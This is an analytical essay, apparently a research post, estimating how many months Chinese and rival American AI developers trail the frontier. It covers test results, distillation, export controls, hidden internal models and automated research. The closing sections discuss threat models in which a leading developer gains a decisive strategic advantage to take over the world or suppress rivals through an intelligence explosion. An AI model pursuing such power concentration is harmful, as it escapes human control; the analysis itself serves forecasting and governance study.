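Hacking tests showed a larger gap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing institutes gave the model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes didn't convert these results into months, but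 they show that a model can match the leaders at web design and still be well behind them at something more dangerous.

### Public tests flatter the followers

Developers can train their models on problems that closely resemble a public test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. This is harder to do with unpublished tests. A follower eager to look competitive has a strong reason to train this way, and developers also choose which results to publish.

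CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to a list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad.

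Two of CAISI's nine tests in this evaluation were private or nearly so. One, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on it, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of programming, the same three models scored 74%, 79% and 81%.

To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability:

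**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

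CAISI's next major evaluation found a smaller gap. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and rated the model's coding ability between those of two Anthropic models that were three to nine weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, which puts it six months behind.

But Chinese models may not have gained two months on American models between those evaluations. CAISI left abstract reasoning out of the later one, and DeepSeek's model had scored only 46% on it, against 79% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about 42%, no better than DeepSeek's model.

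The estimates for hacking are closer together. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was as good as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found the same four-month gap on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks GLM-5.2 only matched a model that was nearly seven months old. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

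These figures all describe past gaps, which matters more than usual for hacking because the models that GLM-5.2 matched came before a large jump in ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump, so defenders could have longer than four to seven months.

### Is China catching up?

Most of the figures so far are for open-weight models, because outsiders can download and test them. The figures also serve as estimates of the US lead over China, since the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. However, the open-weight gap and the national gap aren't identical. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in early December 2026, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, about three months further behind than Moonshot's model.

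The strongest evidence that followers are catching up faster comes from Cloutier and colleagues. They divide the history of language models into three eras and give each its own tests, because old tests become too easy. In each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first important closed one. This took eight and a half months for the reasoning models that began with o1-preview, and 4.8 months for the agents that began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or six months if measured from GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time roughly halves in each era.

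Three eras are very few data points for a trend, and the result depends on which model is chosen to start each one. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their tests. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5, but the team still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

Epoch AI's figures don't show the same improvement. Epoch earlier estimated that open-weight models were three months and about 7 ECI points behind, slightly closer than the four months and 8 points it has found since January 2026. The point gaps can't be compared reliably, because ECI scores can change as new results come in. For example, Epoch originally likened 7 points to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but those models are now less than 3 points apart. scaling01's trend lines also show the United States gradually pulling away on the ECI, but Chinese models catching up on the Intelligence Index.

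Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would take. In September, Mozilla put the gap between closed and open models at about 4.4 months. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla supports open-source software and has a reason to prefer a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

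Estimates from the autumn still differed widely. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that DeepSeek's breakthrough had cut the gap from two or three years to two or three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Nine months is a possible maximum, so it doesn't contradict a smaller average. A week later, Raschka found a gap of three months.

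For general use, the best Chinese model at the end of 2026 is probably about three months behind the leading models. For the abilities that people worry about most, the lag looks more like four to eight months, based on the tests that are hardest to prepare for. The percentage gap fell from 15% to 3% within a year, but the lag in time has shrunk more slowly than those figures suggest.

The leading Chinese company also keeps changing. By Epoch's scores, the best Chinese model came from Moonshot in January 2026, Alibaba at the end of March, Z.ai a week later and Moonshot again on 20 April. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones. Because China has so many competitors, trouble at any one of them does little to lengthen the American lead.

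None of these estimates was made while American companies were slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap during a slowdown matters more, and that it could be quite different because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and chips.

### The gap between American companies

OpenAI led in the early years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the leading model for much of the next year and a half, and o1-preview then began the era of reasoning models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Google alternated in the lead during that era, while Anthropic concentrated on coding and seldom competed for the highest scores. They date the next era from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on their tests.

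By ECI score, the lead changed hands seven times between April 2025 and June 2026, going from OpenAI to xAI, back to OpenAI, then to Google, OpenAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The table lists the new high scores from GPT-5 onwards and the number of days until a different company released a model that scored at least as high. The scores are from Epoch AI, except for Fable 5's score of about 160, which is from scaling01.

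| New high score | First match by another company | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 103 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 11 December | 23 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), 11 December 2025 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 5 February | 56 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), 5 February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 14 |
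| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), 19 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 14 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7), 5 March 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5, 9 June | 96 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), 23 April 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5, 9 June | 47 |

The median lead is 47 days, and no lead lasted as long as four months. If Mythos Preview counts as a release, Anthropic matched GPT-5.4 Pro in 33 days instead of 96, and was already ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro when that model came out. The AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading companies are zero to two months apart fits these numbers fairly well.

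The exact order of these models is uncertain because Epoch's confidence interval for each is roughly 10 points wide, and most are within a point or two of the model they overtook. When xAI's Grok 4 took first place in July 2025, it led OpenAI's o3 by 0.16 points.

The dates also depend on when companies choose to release their models. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since the era of agents began. Four of the seven leads in the table are shorter than that, and a fifth is five days longer. A company that looks two weeks behind may already have had an equally good model in testing, or it may have been a month or more behind and then jumped ahead.

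On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points on the Progress Index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI was probably very close behind Anthropic, since in July scaling01 had found the two companies on practically the same path on the Intelligence Index.

Google's lag is harder to estimate. In February 2026 it had the best public model, but on 19 May its newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, still scored below the level OpenAI had reached on 5 March. By that measure Google was at least two and a half months behind, although Flash is its smaller, cheaper line of models. By July, scaling01 placed Google behind the best Chinese developers on the Intelligence Index, but Google's best score on the ECI was still about a point above Kimi K3's. In December, Google was again among the three companies with the strongest public models.

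Meta was about two months behind in the spring. Its Muse Spark, released on 8 April, scored 155.1, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed on 5 February. The evidence on xAI is older. xAI was level with the leader when it released Grok 4, but OpenAI passed it four weeks later. Gul counted three American frontier companies in November, so at most one of Google, Meta and xAI could have been among them alongside Anthropic and OpenAI.

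Some of the American followers are behind a Chinese company. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the third-best model in the world on the Intelligence Index in July 2026. If Anthropic had stopped then, OpenAI would have been the first to take its place, but Moonshot might well have been next, ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

The last table keeps the two kinds of lead apart. The company leads are calculated from the ECI scores and release dates above.

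| Lead | Date | What it compares | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | August 2025 to June 2026 | Each new leader and the next American company to match it | 14 to 103 days, median 47 |
| Company | April 2026 | Meta and the first American companies at its level | About 2 months |
| Company | May 2026 | Google and OpenAI, at the level of GPT-5.4 Pro | At least 2.5 months |
| Company | July 2025 | xAI and OpenAI | About level |
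| **National** | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| National | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with some private tests (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| National | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with some private tests (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| National | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| National | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Intelligence Index and the ECI (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months; 4.4 to 5.3 months |
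| National | November 2026 | Chinese models in general (Ahmed) | Up to 9 months |
| National | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Progress Index (Raschka) | 93 days, or 64 at release |

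## How followers catch up, and what slows them

A follower can catch up by working out for itself what the leader did, usually at a lower cost, or by taking something from the leader, such as an idea, an employee, a model's answers or the model itself. The difference matters most if the leader pauses, because a follower that depends on copying would soon run out of things to copy, while one that makes its own progress could overtake the leader.

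### Old capabilities get cheaper

In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falls like this help followers catch up even if nobody shares anything with them. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each computation:

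**performance = f_a(f_h(money))**

Here f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance. Improving either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys higher performance, so the leader advances too.

According to the paper, computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a fixed capability about every six and a half months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would therefore reach the leader's present level in about 22 months. By then the leader's money also goes ten times as far, so the leader is still about 22 months ahead.

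Budgets grow too, which shortens the lag. The computation behind the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Combined with the nine-month figure for algorithms, that is equivalent to doubling computation every 3.6 months. If leader and follower both keep up this pace and have equally good algorithms, then:

**lag = 3.6 months × log₂(leader's computation ÷ follower's computation)**

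A twofold advantage in computation gives a lead of 3.6 months, and a tenfold advantage gives 12. Transformer and Scott Alexander use a figure of roughly tenfold for the American advantage over China, but China's measured lag on the tests that are hardest to prepare for is only about four to eight months. Some of the difference could come from copying, from algorithms improving faster for language models than for image recognition, or from Chinese companies using a larger share of their chips for training.

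Pilz and colleagues also say that the gap grows if the leader raises its spending faster than the followers do. OpenAI, for example, spent about $4.6 million on computation for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. They say the gap shrinks if useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve while everyone else caught up.

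### Ideas and the people who have them

A follower also saves time by knowing what works. Some of this knowledge comes from published research, but companies now publish much less. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. They didn't measure this, and an outsider can rarely tell whether a new recruit brought an idea or the company had it independently. Staff moves probably spread more knowledge between American companies than between countries. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI.

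When a company releases a model, rivals learn that its capabilities are possible, even if the company keeps its methods secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview. It announced that it had trained the model to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, but it kept the details and most of the model's reasoning private. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which also relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes R1 as broadly level with o1 in mathematics and science.

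R1 was also much cheaper to train and use. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), while o1-preview cost $60. The reported computing cost of training was $5.6 million for the underlying model and about $0.3 million for the reinforcement learning, compared with an estimated $79 million for GPT-4.

That comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs, and Taboga notes that later analyses cast doubt on the company's claims. GPT-4 was also almost two years older than R1. Pilz and colleagues mention that Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 after two years for a tenth of the price. A similar fall would have brought the cost of GPT-4 down to about $8 million by January 2025, so DeepSeek could have gained most of its apparent advantage by coming later.

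Nor did R1 put DeepSeek in front. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, a month earlier.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, followers can start from the finished model instead of training their own. The developer can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot also released a technical report and three of its tools for training models.

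This route takes a follower only as far as the best open model. Since the best open models are mostly Chinese, it does little to help China's leading developers catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI. It could be more useful to American companies that have fallen behind Moonshot AI. They would still need a lot of hardware, because Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on at least 64 connected AI chips.

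### Distillation and theft

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a Chinese team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it in training. Developers can also use the teacher to grade the student's own answers.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 of o1's answers to help train an Alibaba model. Copying can therefore begin within two months of a model's release, but this example isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 this way.

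Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in Intelligence Index scores and found that Chinese developers' scores had risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. But that could also be because Chinese companies trained for the kinds of task in the index, or because they found it easier to improve once others had shown them how.

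Theft could close a gap much faster. Stolen weights are useful at once but go out of date. Stolen training methods would take longer to use, since the follower would have to train its own model, but it could also apply them to later models. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors and governments may try to steal the weights of highly capable models. They don't estimate how likely this is, and none of the public accounts of R1 or Kimi K3 depends on stolen weights.

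### Kimi K3: how close a follower came

Kimi K3 differed from R1 in both size and price. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and was the largest open-weight model so far. Taboga calls it a near-frontier model "priced like one".

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
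| Price of leading American models | $60 (o1-preview) | $50 (Fable 5), $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

K3 came closest to the American models in programming and office work. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, it matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, a skill that speeds up AI research. It came second to Fable 5 on a test of long business projects.

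Moonshot admitted that K3's overall performance trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the difference. K3 also produced text at less than half the speed of either model. Each token cost half as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the Intelligence Index tests, so running the tests cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

K3's largest shortfall was in hacking. On the browser-software test used by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32%, while the strongest American models averaged 76%. But K3 completed the institutes' whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so a follower can be dangerous even when it is well behind the leader.

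Six days after the announcement, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying. He alleged that the company had built a platform for distilling American models, including Fable, and had obtained restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment. In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of secretly training on Claude's answers on a massive scale (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026).

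The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's uneven abilities. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking. That could explain why K3 did badly at hacking, but it also did badly on FrontierMath, and Anthropic has no comparable reason to block hard mathematics. K3 could have been weaker at difficult problems that Moonshot hadn't concentrated on.

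Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so unless Moonshot had access earlier, Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training. Answers from earlier Claude models could have contributed for longer.

### The shortage of chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A tenfold American advantage in computing power would leave China with about 9% of the two countries' combined total. The Institute for Progress figures that Alexander cites, which are for newly added computing power, imply a Chinese share of 3% to 9% with export controls and about a third, or a twofold American advantage, if the United States allowed exports of advanced chips. By the formula above, cutting the advantage from tenfold to twofold would eventually cut the lag from 12 months to less than 4.

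Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small number for a frontier developer. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than that have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

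The rule is too new to have had much measurable effect, but the companies expect one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's average lag would rise by about three months, because the frontier would advance for twice as long between releases.

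Running models takes chips as well. After K3's release, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. A follower can match the leader's model and still be unable to deploy its own as widely.

### Do controls make followers more efficient?

Critics of export controls argue that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to become more efficient. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began. The lead then shrank to months as China relied on better algorithms and "fast following". Many commentators partly credited the controls for R1's efficiency. More recently, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design lets it match models three to four times as large. Gul reports that the food-delivery company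 Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

These examples show that Chinese developers can make good models with fewer or worse chips, but not that more chips would have made their models worse. The shrinking lead also isn't clear evidence against the controls, because Chinese companies were using American chips abroad and nobody knows how fast they would have caught up without restrictions.

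A more efficient method also has a performance effect, meaning that it helps a leader with ten times a follower's computing power just as much as it helps the follower, if the leader learns about it. In January 2025, investors took R1's low cost to mean that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a few days. But demand for AI chips didn't decline over the next eighteen months.

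Moonshot's figures show how hard it is to gain ground this way. The company says K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. If no one else had improved, a tenfold shortage of computing power would have become a fourfold one, and the lag in the formula would have fallen from 12 months to about 7. But 2.5 times a year is almost exactly the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. If American developers improved at a similar rate, Moonshot only kept pace with them.

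Scarcity probably pushes Chinese developers towards efficiency, but the controls still slow them overall. The companies' own behaviour is further evidence of the slowdown, since they went to some trouble to rent chips abroad and expect delays without them.

### Making models harder to copy

The campaign against distillation grew during 2026. On 23 April, Kratsios issued a memorandum accusing groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" copying and calling for American companies and the government to share more information about it. Fudan University treats the memorandum as an escalation of American technology controls. American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

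The American government doesn't oppose distillation in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation, which makes smaller and more efficient models, has "a vital role" in open innovation. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put the accused companies on its trade blacklist by mid-October.

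The companies' own defences may have had more effect. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the launch may slip into 2027. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is the best available sign that distillation matters to a leading Chinese developer, but it comes from a single anonymous source, and a company may prefer to attribute a delay to others' actions.

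Secrecy and security also slow followers. A company can stop publishing its methods, but it can't stop every researcher who knows them from taking another job. Model weights are easier to guard because they are files. In January 2025, the US government created an export-control category for some model weights as part of a wider rule. Four months later it announced that it wouldn't enforce that rule, and a November 2026 rule formally removed the category. Protection against theft therefore depends largely on each company's security.

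### Drawing near or overtaking

Copying alone can't put a follower ahead of the leader. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A model trained on another model's answers can still beat it at particular tasks if its developer adds enough training of its own, and K3 did beat Fable 5 at web design. To pass the leader overall, a follower needs better methods or more computing power, unless the leader slows down.

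To overtake the leader through better methods, a follower would need methods that make up for a large shortage of chips, and would have to keep those methods secret. Chinese developers have tended to publish their weights and technical reports instead. Unless they get many more chips, they are more likely to stay some months behind than to overtake American companies that keep developing AI. If the American companies all stopped, Chinese developers could catch up and then pass them, but probably more slowly than the present lag suggests.

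American rivals are in a much stronger position because they can buy the chips that Chinese companies can't, hire each other's staff and develop their own methods. A company that pauses alone for more than a few months should therefore expect an American rival to pass it, even if nobody copies anything.

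## Unreleased models and automated research

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so the time between rivals' public releases can understate the leader's advantage. The leader could also widen its lead if its unreleased models help it build the next ones faster than its rivals can.

### How long companies keep models to themselves

The clearest dates are for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic later reported that it had polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and that the median respondent estimated the model had roughly quadrupled their output. Staff were therefore using it by the end of March at the latest. On 7 April Anthropic released it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Staff therefore had a model of this class at least 70 days before the public did,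 or 100 days if they had it from the start of March.

OpenAI's gap is harder to measure. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company gave GPT-5.6 Sol to "trusted partners" on 26 June. OpenAI launched the model worldwide 13 days later and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) for the launch. But OpenAI had probably been using Sol internally for longer. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, by itself. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Since OpenAI launched the two models together, Sol probably did this before the public could use either.

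Governments can also affect release dates. When OpenAI began its limited launch, a US export-control directive was keeping Fable 5 off the market, but the directive didn't make Anthropic any less able to build such a model.

To correct a public lead for hidden time, you have to correct it for both companies:

**true lead = public lead + leader's hidden time − follower's hidden time**

Hidden time is the number of days between a company's first internal use of a model and its release. The median public lead between American companies was 47 days. If the leader and the follower both have a hidden time of 70 days, the true lead is also 47 days. If the leader's hidden time stays at 70 days but the follower's is only 14, the true lead is 103 days. If the follower's is 130 days, the follower had the capability 13 days before the leader, even though it released its model later.

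A rival's unreleased models are easy to overlook when estimating a developer's lead. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored only slightly lower on the ECI. OpenAI can't have built that model in 16 days, so it must already have had something close to Mythos Preview in development. Mythos Preview is good evidence that companies hold models well ahead of what the public can use, but weak evidence that Anthropic had the long lead over OpenAI that it first appeared to have.

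Chinese developers may keep finished models private for less time than American ones. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and a company that is behind has good reason to release quickly, though outsiders don't know how long Moonshot's staff had K3 before the announcement. If the American leader keeps models private for ten weeks and the Chinese follower for three, a national lead of four months measured by release dates is really more than five and a half months.

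Few outsiders can check any of this. METR staff saw performance data on unreleased models during eleven weeks at Anthropic, but they didn't have unrestricted access to the models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

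OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish trends in their pretraining loss, which is one sign of internal progress. Pachocki released OpenAI's in November, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a company can measure it long before it has a product to sell. It doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds later, including much of a model's skill at science and programming. Two companies' losses are comparable only if both test on the same text.

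### The feedback loop

Unreleased models matter more if they do AI research, because each better model speeds up work on the next. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces this idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Inside AI companies today, models do more ordinary work. They write the code for experiments, run them and read the results, while people mostly decide what to try.

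Suppose two companies are identical except that one begins six months ahead. Capability levels are measured in months of research at the original speed. Each company's research speed doubles when it reaches level 0, because its models have become good enough to help. The leader is at level 0 from the beginning.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap | Time until the follower reaches the leader's current level |
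|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 | 6 months |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 months |

The capability gap doubles, but the lead stays at six months because the follower gets the same boost six months later. This would be true however many times their speed doubled.

Daniel Kokotajlo missed this distinction in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, and later corrected himself in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one group to take over the world, whether or not it tries. Kokotajlo had argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world, so if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.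 He thought a company could hold such a lead for several years, because a leader that keeps its discoveries secret makes new ones faster than its rivals.

He confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares the two companies to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

If the companies also share ideas, the lead in time shrinks. Suppose the leader has 600 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a month. The follower is six months behind. If public discoveries speed the follower up tenfold, it can gain 600 ideas in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need 6,000 secret ideas, which is hard if most of its progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use. Kokotajlo concluded that leads shorten automatically when the whole field speeds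 up, unless the leader produces a large share of the progress itself.

His correction doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. A commenter on the review asked whether such an advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, a fixed six-month lead becomes more dangerous as research speeds up. At ten times the original speed, six months of research produces progress that would have taken five years before.

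The larger capability gap doesn't let the leader pause for longer. If the leader in the table stops all research in month 6, the follower still catches up in month 12. But the leader now gives up twice as much progress by stopping. The pause might also achieve less, unless AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else.

### What could widen the lead in time

The two companies in the example differ only in their starting dates. The lead in time grows if the follower gets a smaller boost from its models than the leader did. If the follower's speed rises only to 1.5 times the original, it is eight months behind by month 6 and ten months behind by month 12.

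A shortage of chips is the most likely reason for a smaller boost. A company with fewer chips than its rival can still hire as many human researchers, but AI researchers run on chips, so a company with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many of them, as well as larger experiments. Export controls on China would then limit Chinese research labour too, so automated research is more likely to widen the US lead over China than the lead between American companies.

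Money can create a second loop in which better models earn revenue that pays for more computing power. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI. But Anthropic started with less revenue, so this loop was helping a smaller company catch up.

The leader can also keep its best research tools to itself. In the example, suppose it sells the model that doubled its speed, and the follower gets the full benefit from the day of release. If the leader sells at once, its lead falls from six months to three. If it waits two months, its lead falls to four, and if it waits six months or more, it keeps the whole lead. With a hidden time of ten weeks, like Anthropic's with Mythos Preview, it would keep a little over four months. A leader that wants to stay ahead therefore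 has a reason other than safety to delay release. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists a growing gap between internal and public models among the risks of automated research, because the gap would concentrate power in the leading company.

Two groups of researchers have tried to estimate how fast the loop could run. Forethought, a research organisation, uses r for the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the amount of research done per day. Each doubling in quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. For example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, and Forethought's range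 of estimates includes both possibilities.

The AI Futures Model, from Kokotajlo's group, separates coding from research taste, the judgement to pick informative experiments. Better taste gets more progress out of the same chips, so a shortage of computing power need not stop the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

An intelligence explosion would make the capability gap between identical companies enormous, even though it wouldn't by itself lengthen the lead in time. A leader six months ahead might finish its explosion before the follower's began. The leader could then use its advantage to slow the follower down, which could make a small lead permanent.

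### What could keep it from widening

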